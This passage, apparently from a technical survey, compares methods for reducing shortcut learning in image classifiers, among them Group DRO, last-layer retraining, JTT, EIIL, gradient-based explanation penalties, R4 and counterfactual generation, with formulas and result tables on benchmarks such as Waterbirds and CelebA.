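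The method may still help a person notice such a feature. Wäldchen and colleagues extend their bound to biased datasets and show that the features Merlin sends will mostly be either informative in the real world or misrepresented in the data. Their example is a well-known photo collection in which water strongly predicts the label "boat". If Merlin keeps sending patches of water as evidence for boats, a person looking at them can see that something is wrong with the photographs. Morgana contributes only by keeping Merlin honest, and noticing the problem relies on Merlin's selections and on a person who knows that water is not a boat.

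Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge that although the adversary prevents spurious correlations in the masks, these "might still be present in the original data". They cite a later variant of the game, invariant rationalization, as progress towards finding causal features. They leave it to society to decide whether a feature such as "relationship" amounts to discrimination.

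## The case for group robustness methods

Supporters of group robustness methods see no need to search for misleading evidence when the training data already contain counterexamples. In Waterbirds, 240 training images show a bird against the background typical of the other class, so supporters would give those images more weight. Deciding which examples to weight more takes prior knowledge, which Sagawa and colleagues put into the definition of the groups. If someone suspects that a model will rely on the background, they group the images by bird type and background, and training then adjusts each group's weight.

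### A game over group weights

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, minimizes the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. An earlier algorithm picked the single worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. In their version, the opponent spreads weights $q_g$ over all the groups, with the weights adding up to 1, and the classifier minimizes $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$. The best choice for the opponent is still to put all the weight on the worst group, so the solution stays the same, but the opponent moves towards that choice gradually:

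$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}.$$

Suppose the four groups start with a weight of 0.25 each and have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.5. With a step size $\eta$ of 1, the opponent multiplies the first three weights by $e^{0.1} \approx 1.11$ and the last by $e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$. After rescaling, the last group has a weight of 0.57 and the others 0.14 each. The classifier then takes a step in which the last group counts four times as much as any other. If the losses did not change, a second round would raise the last group's weight to 0.85. With a step size of 0.01, the first round would have raised that weight only from 0.25 to 0.253.

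This opponent is much weaker than Morgana. It controls only four numbers, has no access to the images, and cannot add new groups to those already defined. But its search is easy. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex in the parameters, which it is not for neural networks, averaging the classifiers from $T$ steps gives a worst-group loss that approaches the best possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$.

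A simpler approach is to fix the weights in advance so that every group counts equally. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 88.0%, compared with 91.4% for Group DRO, so most of the gain came without an adversarial game. In the convex case, some set of fixed weights always gives the same solution as Group DRO, but for neural networks such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two examples in which Group DRO finds a compromise with a loss of at most 0.6 on each, while any fixed weighting favours one example and leaves the other with a loss of 1.0.

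### Why Group DRO needed strong regularization

At first the method did little. A large network can memorize all 56 waterbirds on land, which leaves every group with a training loss near zero and the opponent with no high-loss group to emphasize. On Waterbirds, Group DRO with ordinary settings reached 100% training accuracy in every group but only 76.9% test accuracy on the worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task is to recognize blond hair and the spurious feature is gender, its worst-group test accuracy was 41.1%, the same as standard training.

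Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the network from fitting everything, either with a much stronger penalty on large weights or by ending training after one pass through the data. A network that has to make some errors must in effect choose which groups to make them in, and the two objectives lead to opposite choices:

| Worst-group test accuracy | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
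| Waterbirds, usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, one pass | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, usual settings | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, one pass | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Even with the strong penalty, the smallest group in Waterbirds lost 15.4 points of accuracy between training and testing, and the largest lost 1.0. A further correction adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss so that the opponent gives small groups more weight. With $C = 2$, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

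Any adversary that works by raising the training loss has the same problem. If the classifier can memorize the training examples, it can reach zero training loss while still relying on the shortcut.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer combines the features that earlier layers have computed into a score for each class. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that standard training usually learns the core feature well enough and then gives it too little weight in this final step. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), has three stages:

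1. Train a network in the standard way, shortcut and all.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Fit a new last layer on a small set in which every group has the same number of examples.

The third stage is ordinary logistic regression, with a penalty that favors leaving unneeded features out of the new layer. To use more of the data, Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the regression ten times on different balanced samples and average the weights.

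Their evidence comes from testing the trained networks on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on data with the usual 95% correlation scored 73.8% on the worst group of ordinary test images but 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained with no counterexamples scored 38.4% on ordinary images but still reached 94% on grey ones, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start.

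All of these networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large general photo collection, and may have learned much about birds from it. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested small networks without such training, on images with an easy digit in the top half, which served as the shortcut, and a harder object in the bottom half. When the digit agreed with the label every time, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer fitted on balanced data still recovered the core feature when the bottom half was another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably when it was a photograph of a car or a truck. When the correlation between digit and label was 95% or 99%, the new layer came close to the best possible accuracy on all three tasks.

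If this is right, exposing a shortcut before the network relies on it matters less than it seems, because the network can learn the shortcut first and easily lose it later if someone has balanced data for the repair. But the core feature may be gone by the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue that networks sometimes discard important attributes before that layer, and they improved worst-group accuracy by selecting features from every layer.

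Later work had suggested that retraining the last layer helps even on unbalanced data, which would be hard to explain if the benefit comes from counterexamples. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) traced this to hidden differences in balance between the retraining and training sets. The benefit disappeared when they gave both sets the same proportions. Automatic feature reweighting, which appears to do without group labels, weights each held-out example in proportion to $e^{-\gamma p}$, where $p$ is the probability the first model assigned to the right class. With $\gamma = 4$, an image with $p = 0.1$ counts 30 times as much as one from the same class with $p = 0.95$. Since the first model does worst on counterexamples, this weighting balances the groups. Hill and colleagues conclude that last-layer methods without group labels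 probably can't outperform DFR.

### Inferring the groups

Labelling the background of every training image is expensive. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), by a different team from the one behind A2I, introduces a method called JTT that uses a model's errors instead. JTT first trains a standard model for a limited number of passes and collects the training images that model gets wrong. It then trains a second model, counting each of those images several times. The first round of training has to stop early, because a model that has memorized the training set makes no errors on it.

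On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19.1% of the set but only 1.2% of the training data. Roughly half of the set was waterbirds on water, where the background predicts the correct label. These images were apparently included because waterbirds are the rarer class, and removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy only to 86.0%. So the method works by changing the proportions of the groups, much as its supporters would predict, and the choice of images within each group hardly matters.

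Liu and colleagues also tested CVaR DRO, a method that gives the opponent more freedom. The opponent picks a fixed share of the training examples, those with the highest current loss, regardless of group. This method reached 75.9% on Waterbirds, barely above the 72.6% of standard training. Waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the examples picked, and the selection kept changing. Other images, such as blurred photographs, can also have high loss, so selecting by loss alone does not separate them from counterexamples. JTT had a similar problem when it recomputed its error set every 10 or 20 passes, although recomputing every 50 passes gave 88.6%, slightly better than leaving the set unchanged.

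Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL) is closer to an adversarial search. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, take a trained reference model and look for the division of the training data that makes its predictions least consistent. If $\Phi(x_i)$ is the reference model's score for image $i$ and $q_i(e)$ the probability of placing that image in environment $e$, they choose $q$ to maximize

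$$\left\| \nabla_w \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\,\Phi(x_i),\, y_i\big) \right\| \quad \text{at } w = 1.$$

The factor $w$ changes how confident the model is, so a large gradient means that a change in confidence would greatly alter the loss in that environment. Suppose the reference model uses only the background. It is then right on every image where background and bird agree, so more confidence would lower the loss there, but it is wrong on every counterexample, where more confidence would raise the loss. Separating these two groups therefore gives the largest gradients. EIIL then uses Group DRO or a similar method to train a new model on the two environments.

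Most of the counterexamples in Waterbirds ended up in the same environment, and worst-group accuracy rose from 60.3% to 78.7%. Group DRO with the true groups reached 84.6% in the same comparison.

EIIL depends on a reference model that relies on the shortcut. Creager and colleagues showed this with coloured digits by varying how many labels were wrong. With a quarter of the labels wrong, colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, and the reference model used colour. EIIL then scored 68.4% when the link between colour and label was reversed, compared with 13.8% for standard training. When fewer than a tenth of the labels were wrong, shape was the better predictor and the reference model used it. Standard training did well, but EIIL failed because it split the images into environments by whether shape predicted the label correctly. EIIL worked at every noise level with a reference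 model built to use only colour, but building one requires knowing the shortcut, which cannot be identified from training data alone.

### Results then and now

The original papers report these worst-group accuracies, with the standard-training row taken from the JTT paper:

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Tuning | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| EIIL | Tuning | 78.7% | – |
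| JTT | Tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| DFR | Tuning and the last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Recent papers give similar figures, but partly because they reuse the old ones. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) states that its Waterbirds and CelebA numbers for these four methods come from earlier papers. *SAGE* (2026) lists DFR at 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, with the same margins of error as in 2022, so these figures were probably copied too. Its table also lists Group DRO at 89.9% on Waterbirds and DISC, which uses no group labels, at 88.7%. The advantage of having labels has become small on this benchmark.

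Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) give a less favourable picture of group robustness methods in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. They trained every model from scratch and tuned it without group labels. Their own method learns what images of each class look like and picks the class that makes a new image most probable. Such a model has to represent the whole image, including the bird, so it cannot stop learning once the background predicts the label.

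| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 32.2% | 50.5% |
| JTT | 32.9% | 42.1% |
| DFR, balanced by class only | 31.6% | 68.9% |
| Generative classifier | 79.4% | 69.4% |

JTT loses its advantage, and on CelebA it does worse than standard training. The DFR row is not a fair test of DFR, because without group labels the researchers could balance only the classes. Training from scratch also removes the ImageNet features that Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds networks started with, and a network that has seen fewer than 5,000 photographs may not have learned to recognize birds. The large gap on Waterbirds therefore combines at least two effects. On CelebA, the generative classifier leads by only half a point.

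### Choosing a model without group labels

The tuning column in the first of those tables matters because the results of a method such as JTT can depend heavily on how its settings are chosen. These settings include when to stop training the first model and how much extra weight to give its errors. Liu and colleagues chose them by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate set of images with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Two other methods that need no group labels in training also fell, one of them from 78.0% to 44.1% on Waterbirds. *ProME* (2026) still lists JTT, EIIL and automatic feature reweighting among the methods that use validation groups to select a model.

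One reply is that a small number of group labels is enough. JTT kept its accuracy on Waterbirds with a validation set of 119 images, though its accuracy dropped to 76.0% with half as many. Kirichenko and colleagues more boldly recommend using group labels to train the last layer too, since nearly everyone in the field already uses them for tuning.

Both replies assume that the validation set contains enough counterexamples. The Waterbirds validation set does, because Sagawa and colleagues placed half of each class on each background. They warn that tuning would be harder and noisier with a skewed set. If the roughly 1,200 validation images had the same proportions as the training data, only about 14 would show waterbirds on land, and a single image would change that group's accuracy by seven points. With two validation images per minority group, model selection becomes completely unreliable,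 as Delzer and Bender (2026) found in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

Group robustness methods can avoid group labels entirely, with some loss of accuracy. Kumar (*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, 2026) trains a standard model to the end and then applies the same small disturbance to every training image. Predictions for counterexamples flip far more often, because the model has memorized them individually instead of classifying them by a general rule. Giving these images more weight raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar used the true groups. This recovers over four fifths of the gain without a labelled validation set or a decision about when to stop the first model.

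### Shortcuts that nobody has labelled

The objection that Group DRO protects only against shortcuts someone has thought of is harder to answer. Suppose that, whatever the background, a photographer's signature appeared on 95% of the waterbird photographs and 5% of the landbird photographs. A classifier that used only the signature would misclassify 5% of the photographs in each of the four groups. Its worst-group accuracy would be 95%, and Group DRO would not detect the shortcut.

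Group DRO can help even when the groups are not exactly right. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues withheld the gender labels and instead supplied labels for lipstick and four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the gender labels and 37.8% for standard training. But lipstick is a close stand-in for gender, and the signature example has no such stand-in. Labelling more attributes helps only up to a point, since each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups. The five attributes in this test already made 64 groups, which CelebA could support with its 162,770 training images, whereas Waterbirds has only 4,795.

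JTT and EIIL don't need a list of attributes for training, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the labelled validation set still requires someone to know about the shortcut. The first model in each method also tends to reveal whichever shortcut it learned most readily, so a second one can go undetected. An opponent that searches the images themselves is most useful here, if it can find that second shortcut.

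Correct group labels are not always enough, because the makeup of a group can change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within a minority group of Waterbirds between training and testing. Most existing methods lost worst-group accuracy, even though every image still had the right group label.

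## The case for regularizing a model's explanations

Group robustness methods give counterexamples more weight, but there are none to weight if every waterbird in the training set is on water. Explanation-based regularization can work without them. Someone who knows the task can often say which parts of an input are irrelevant, such as the background of a bird photograph, and training can then penalize the model for using those parts.

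### Right for the right reasons

The standard form of this penalty comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They explain a prediction by its *input gradient*, which measures how much the model's output would change if each input value changed slightly. An annotator sets $A_{nd}$ to 1 if value $d$ of example $n$ is irrelevant and to 0 otherwise. Training then minimizes

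$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} \;+\; \lambda_1 \underbrace{\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} \;+\; \lambda_2 \underbrace{\sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{small weights}}.$$

The "right answers" term is the usual loss, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the model's probability for class $k$. The "right reasons" term adds up the squared gradients at the marked values, so it is zero only if all of those gradients are zero. The last term is an ordinary penalty on large weights.

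Suppose we reduce a picture to two numbers. The bird $x_1$ is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, the background $x_2$ is 1 for water and −1 for land, and the mask covers $x_2$. The model computes $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and gives "waterbird" the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. With two classes, the derivative in the "right reasons" term works out as $(1-2p)\,w_2$. For a waterbird on water, two possible sets of weights compare as follows:

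| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Right answers | Right reasons | Small weights | $p$ if the same bird is on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.049 | 3.28 | 5 | 0.27 |
| (3, 0) | 0.049 | 0 | 9 | 0.95 |

If every training picture shows waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, a model that uses the bird and a model that uses the background fit the data equally well, and the penalty on large weights slightly favours the one that uses the background. Only the "right reasons" term favours the model that uses the bird, which will still work when a waterbird appears on land.

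Ross and colleagues tested this on Decoy MNIST, which adds a small grey square to one corner of each MNIST digit. The shade of the square indicated the digit in every training image, so there were no counterexamples, but it was random in the test images. Their network scored 96% on ordinary digits but only 55% on the decoy test set. With masks over the squares, it matched its score on ordinary digits.

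The method can work when only a small share of the images have masks. In a smaller test, two rules fitted the data equally well, and the network always learned the same one. Masks on about 5% of the images were enough to make it learn the other rule. When every training batch included some images with masks, 50 masks (0.2% of the data) were enough.

The strength $\lambda_1$ is harder to choose, because validation images usually contain the same shortcut as the training images. Ross and colleagues recommend raising it until the first two terms are about the same size. In their test, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger value reduced the model to guessing. This rule needs no group labels, unlike the tuning that JTT depends on.

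### Looking for another explanation

If nobody knows what to mask, Ross and colleagues suggest training several models one after another. After the first model trains normally, a program masks the input values where that model's gradients are largest, by default at least 67% of the maximum. The next model trains with this mask, the program adds the input values where the new model's gradients are largest, and the process repeats. An expert then compares the models and picks the one with the most sensible reasons.

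On Decoy MNIST, the second model already matched the score on ordinary digits, without anyone marking the grey squares. By the last round, some models were using the squares again. The procedure also does not distinguish shortcuts from core features. If the first model had used the shape of the digit, the second would have had to avoid it. EIIL has the same weakness when its reference model relies on the core feature, but with this procedure, a person sees the alternative models before choosing one.

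### Penalizing a concept instead of a region

A mask works when the shortcut is a grey square in a corner, but it is much less useful when the shortcut is the colour cast of a whole photograph or the size of an object, since these affect the same pixels as the core feature.

RR-ClArC, which Maximilian Dreyer and colleagues introduced in 2024, penalizes a direction in the network's internal activations instead. Delzer and Bender describe how it works. Suppose the shortcut is a watermark. Within one class, the method compares the activations $a$ of images with and without the watermark. The preferred estimate of the watermark's direction $v$ is the covariance between the activations and the watermark label, divided by the variance of the label. For a yes-or-no label, this is simply the average activation with the watermark minus the average without it. Leaving out the class weights, the loss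 is

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $f(a)$ is the score that the rest of the network computes from the activations. The penalty is large if moving the activations towards "watermark" changes the score. An older relative, P-ClArC, leaves the loss alone and removes the component along $v$ from every image's activations.

Both methods require labels for at least a sample of images, showing which ones contain the shortcut. But they can work without images from one of the four groups. If watermarks occur only on horse pictures, the method can still find the direction by comparing horse pictures with and without them.

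### A small gradient does not rule out reliance

The gradient describes how a model's score changes only very close to a training example. Suppose the score depends on a masked value that is either 0 or 1 in every training image. The score is 0 when the value is below 0.4, rises to 1 as the value goes from 0.4 to 0.6, and stays at 1 above that. The gradient and the penalty are then zero at every training image, yet changing the value from 0 to 1 reverses the prediction.

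Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients can vanish far from the decision boundary. They penalize gradients of log probabilities partly because these are more consistent far from the boundary, but this does not help if the score is flat. A network can also learn to keep a feature out of its explanations while still using it, as in the census experiment by Wäldchen and colleagues. On Decoy MNIST, at least, test accuracy recovered, which shows that the penalty reduced the model's reliance on the spurious feature and did not merely improve the explanation.

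Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, respond by adding an opponent. Their method, R4, penalizes the largest gradient that the opponent can find by changing the masked part of the input:

$$\max_{\|\xi\|<\epsilon}\; \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m\odot \xi)\big\|.$$

Here $m$ is the mask, $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change $\xi$. In the example above, an opponent with $\epsilon = 0.5$ can reach the steep part of the curve, where the gradient is 5, but an opponent with $\epsilon = 0.3$ cannot. If the gradient stays below $\delta$ throughout the region, no change of size $\epsilon$ to the masked part can move the score by more than $\delta\epsilon$.

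Finding the exact maximum is intractable for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues try three approximations. One samples random changes and keeps the worst. Another follows the gradient towards a bad change, as an adversarial attack would. The third, a "certified" version, calculates an upper limit that no change can exceed. They report these worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Decoy MNIST | Film reviews with a planted shortcut | Skin lesions | Plants |
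|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 22.4% | 0.1% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 85.4% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| R4, random | 88.9% | 74.0% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| R4, attack | 89.5% | 83.0% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| R4, certified | 94.7% | – | 71.5% | 82.3% |

Some of these figures vary widely between runs. On the plant photographs, the random version had a standard deviation of 29 points, compared with about 1 for the certified version. Still, every version of R4 beat the original penalty on every dataset in the table. Ghitu and colleagues also found that masks on a fifth of the training examples were enough.

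Unlike Morgana, R4's opponent can change the background instead of hiding it, so it can test the model on backgrounds that never occur in the data. But it can only change what someone has already marked as irrelevant.

### Generating the missing counterexamples

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, do without masks and group labels. Their method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), starts from a trained classifier and works as follows:

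1. For each image, choose a class other than the one the classifier predicts.
2. Use a diffusion model, a generator trained on the same images, to change the picture as little as possible until the classifier switches to that class.
3. Have a teacher compare the two pictures and decide whether the true label has changed.
4. If it has not, add the new picture to the training data with its original label. Otherwise, discard it.
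5. Retrain the classifier, and repeat if necessary.

Suppose a classifier is meant to recognize smiles but relies on a watermark that is usually bolder on smiling faces. Given an unsmiling face with a faint watermark, the generator makes the watermark bolder, and the classifier switches to "smiling". The teacher rejects the new label because the person is still not smiling, and the training set gains a counterexample, an unsmiling face with a bold watermark. If the classifier had relied on the mouth, the generator would have drawn a smile and the teacher would have accepted the new label. Researchers can also use the share of changed pictures that the teacher accepts to choose between models, so they don't need a validation set with group labels.

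CFKD resembles Morgana in that both search for inputs that make the current classifier err, so both can expose only shortcuts that the classifier already uses. Morgana can select only what a real image contains, but CFKD's generator can paint water behind a landbird even if no landbird in the data has a water background. On two datasets, CFKD still worked when the shortcut agreed with the label in every training image.

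Morgana's evidence needs no new label, because hiding part of a landbird picture never turns the bird into a waterbird. The drawback of using a generator is that it may change the bird itself, and only a teacher who checks the result can tell. When Bender and colleagues replaced the teacher with one that decided at random, the classifier fell to chance level. Three other teachers all improved the classifier: a person, a program with masks of the core feature, and an "oracle" (a model trained on data without the shortcut).

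The choice of generator also matters. Bender and colleagues use one that avoids changes too subtle for people to understand and searches for several different changes to each image. On tissue images from two hospitals, it raised average accuracy over the four groups from 55.3% to 78.7%. None of the three older generators they tried raised it above 55.3%.

### A comparison with very few counterexamples

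Delzer and Bender compared CFKD and the two ClArC methods with Group DRO and DFR on five image tasks:

| Dataset | What the model should recognize | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Whether a person is smiling | Boldness of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Blond hair | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer in a tissue sample | Colour cast of the hospital's images |
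| Follicles | Growth stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

They made two versions of each of the first four, with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of the images in each class, which left only eight counterexamples per class for training. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly between the two values of the shortcut and the other was split 98 to 2. They kept the natural proportions of Follicles, with 272 counterexamples among 1,507 images.

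They trained one small network from scratch for each version, and every method started from that same network and tried to correct it. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four groups. All methods except CFKD had the true group labels. The last row is the mean of the nine results above it.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
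| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
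| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

The explanation-based methods generally did better, and CFKD came first in six of nine cases. Its lead was much smaller on worst-group accuracy, where it came first in four cases. Mean worst-group accuracy was 63.4% for CFKD, 60.5% for RR-ClArC, 48.4% for Group DRO, 47.9% for P-ClArC and 35.8% for DFR. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender inspected the generated tissue images but could not work out what had gone wrong.

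The experiments put the group robustness methods at a disadvantage. DFR's inventors recommend fitting the last layer on images the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender took DFR's images from the training set so that all methods had the same data. In most cases DFR had 32 images, and the network usually classified them all correctly already, which left almost no error to learn from. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images, it came second. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to repair one that had already memorized the counterexamples.

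CFKD, however, had information the other methods lacked. Its teacher was an oracle trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert. The oracle judged four changed pictures for each training and validation image, or about 4,000 pictures for 1,000 images. An expert might judge smiles as well as the oracle did, but the work would be slow, and judging tissue samples would require a pathologist.

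Bender also led the development of CFKD, and Delzer is a co-author of the 2025 paper on it, so the study is not an independent test of the winning method. The two papers also don't count as separate evidence, because their figures for CFKD, Group DRO and P-ClArC are identical on Follicles and the four symmetric datasets. The figures for DFR differ. On symmetric Camelyon17, DFR scores 71.9% in the earlier paper and 63.2% in the later one. A gap that large for one method on one task suggests that we should not give much weight to small differences in the table.

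### Replacing the group labels

The true group labels are rarely available, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which draws a heatmap of the pixels that influenced each prediction and clusters similar heatmaps. If a model uses a watermark for some images and the mouth for others, the two sets of heatmaps should form separate clusters.

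SpRAy gave usable labels for five of the nine dataset versions. Averaged over those five, the change cost the following:

| Method | True labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 69.6 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| P-ClArC | 77.6 | 74.3 |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1 | 75.8 |

CFKD, which uses no group labels, averages 85.0 on the same five. The averages hide large swings. RR-ClArC lost about 11 points on both Follicles and symmetric Smiling but gained 7 on symmetric Squares, even though SpRAy's labels for symmetric Squares were nearly perfect. The tiny validation groups probably explain much of these swings.

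The table understates the drawbacks of using SpRAy because it leaves out the four versions where SpRAy failed, including both versions of CelebA Blond, where the shortcut was gender. Even on symmetric Smiling, which counts as a success, only six of the 30 images that SpRAy put in the group of unsmiling faces with bold watermarks belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew most of the clusters by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have found the same clusters.

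### Can explanations reveal an unknown shortcut?

SpRAy's results bear directly on exposure because the method is meant to reveal shortcuts that nobody has listed. On CelebA Blond it often grouped the pictures by background colour, and on Camelyon17 it picked out a black bar that appeared only in images of healthy tissue. These clusters hid the shortcut that Delzer and Bender were looking for, but the background colour and the black bar may also be real shortcuts that arose by chance in the small samples. Delzer and Bender had no labels to check this.

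An explanation can also miss a shortcut completely. Ross and colleagues joined measurements of iris flowers to medical records of breast tumours, so that either set of features could predict the label. The network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data, so it had relied on them. LIME, a popular method that perturbs an input and fits a simple model to the results, identified one important feature, a tumour measurement. Input gradients did reveal the network's reliance on the flower measurements. Bender and colleagues add that heatmaps can miss sensitivity to size or colour and cannot highlight something absent from an image.

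CFKD reduces this problem because the teacher only has to judge whether a changed picture still shows an unsmiling face, without needing to suspect the watermark. CFKD can still miss a shortcut if the generator never changes it, and an accepted picture does not prove that the classifier relies on nothing else.

### Damage to core features

A penalty can also suppress features the model should learn. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, study this in a model whose last layer sums three kinds of features: core features an expert has identified, core features nobody has identified, and shortcuts. The penalties they test mostly fall on everything the expert has not identified, because the model cannot distinguish unidentified core features from shortcuts.

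Suppose the right answer is twice the value of an unidentified core feature, and a shortcut matches that feature exactly in training. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights is the same whether the weight of 2 goes to the core feature or to the shortcut, so the trained model may well put it on the shortcut. A penalty on squared weights is smallest when each gets a weight of 1, which halves the reliance on the shortcut but also halves the use of the core feature.

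In Hong and colleagues' simulations, all the penalties worked when the shortcut was correlated only with identified core features. When it was also correlated with unidentified core features, every penalty failed except one that was scaled for each feature by an accurate estimate of that feature's causal effect. In a small neural network, the methods failed even in the first case.

These penalties act on a model's weights, whereas Ross and colleagues' penalty acts on gradients at places a person has marked. An accurate mask supplies much the same knowledge as the accurate causal estimates, so the result is not a direct argument against masks, but it does suggest what to expect when a mask is inaccurate or a concept direction mixes a shortcut with a core feature. Delzer and Bender warn of this for P-ClArC, which removes the same direction from every image, including anything useful that lies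 along it.

More direct evidence comes from Ghitu and colleagues' results on skin lesions, where the masks were noisy and incomplete. The original gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 51.7% to 63.0% but lowered average accuracy over the groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. They found that the model had become insensitive to the lesion as well as to the masked areas. They attribute this to the method's need for a strong penalty on large weights, which weakens all features alike. With the same masks, the random version of R4 reached 78.2% on the worst group and 87.3% on average, so the drop in average accuracy came from the form of the penalty, not from the masks.

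## Does the opponent need counterexamples in the training data?

Masks, group labels and human teachers all give the training procedure knowledge that the labelled images lack. Morgana adds no such knowledge. This limits which shortcuts the game can expose, for the following reasons:

1. Morgana can select only what an input contains. Wäldchen and colleagues make this part of their definition of a selector.
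2. To fool Arthur with a shortcut, Morgana has to find it in an input that belongs to a different class from the one the shortcut indicates.
3. If the shortcut agrees with the label in every training example, no such input exists.

Morgana therefore cannot fool Arthur with a spurious feature that always matches the label in the data, so training does not discourage Arthur from relying on it. If every landbird in the data stands in a forest, Morgana can hide the bird and show only trees, but Arthur will still correctly answer "landbird".

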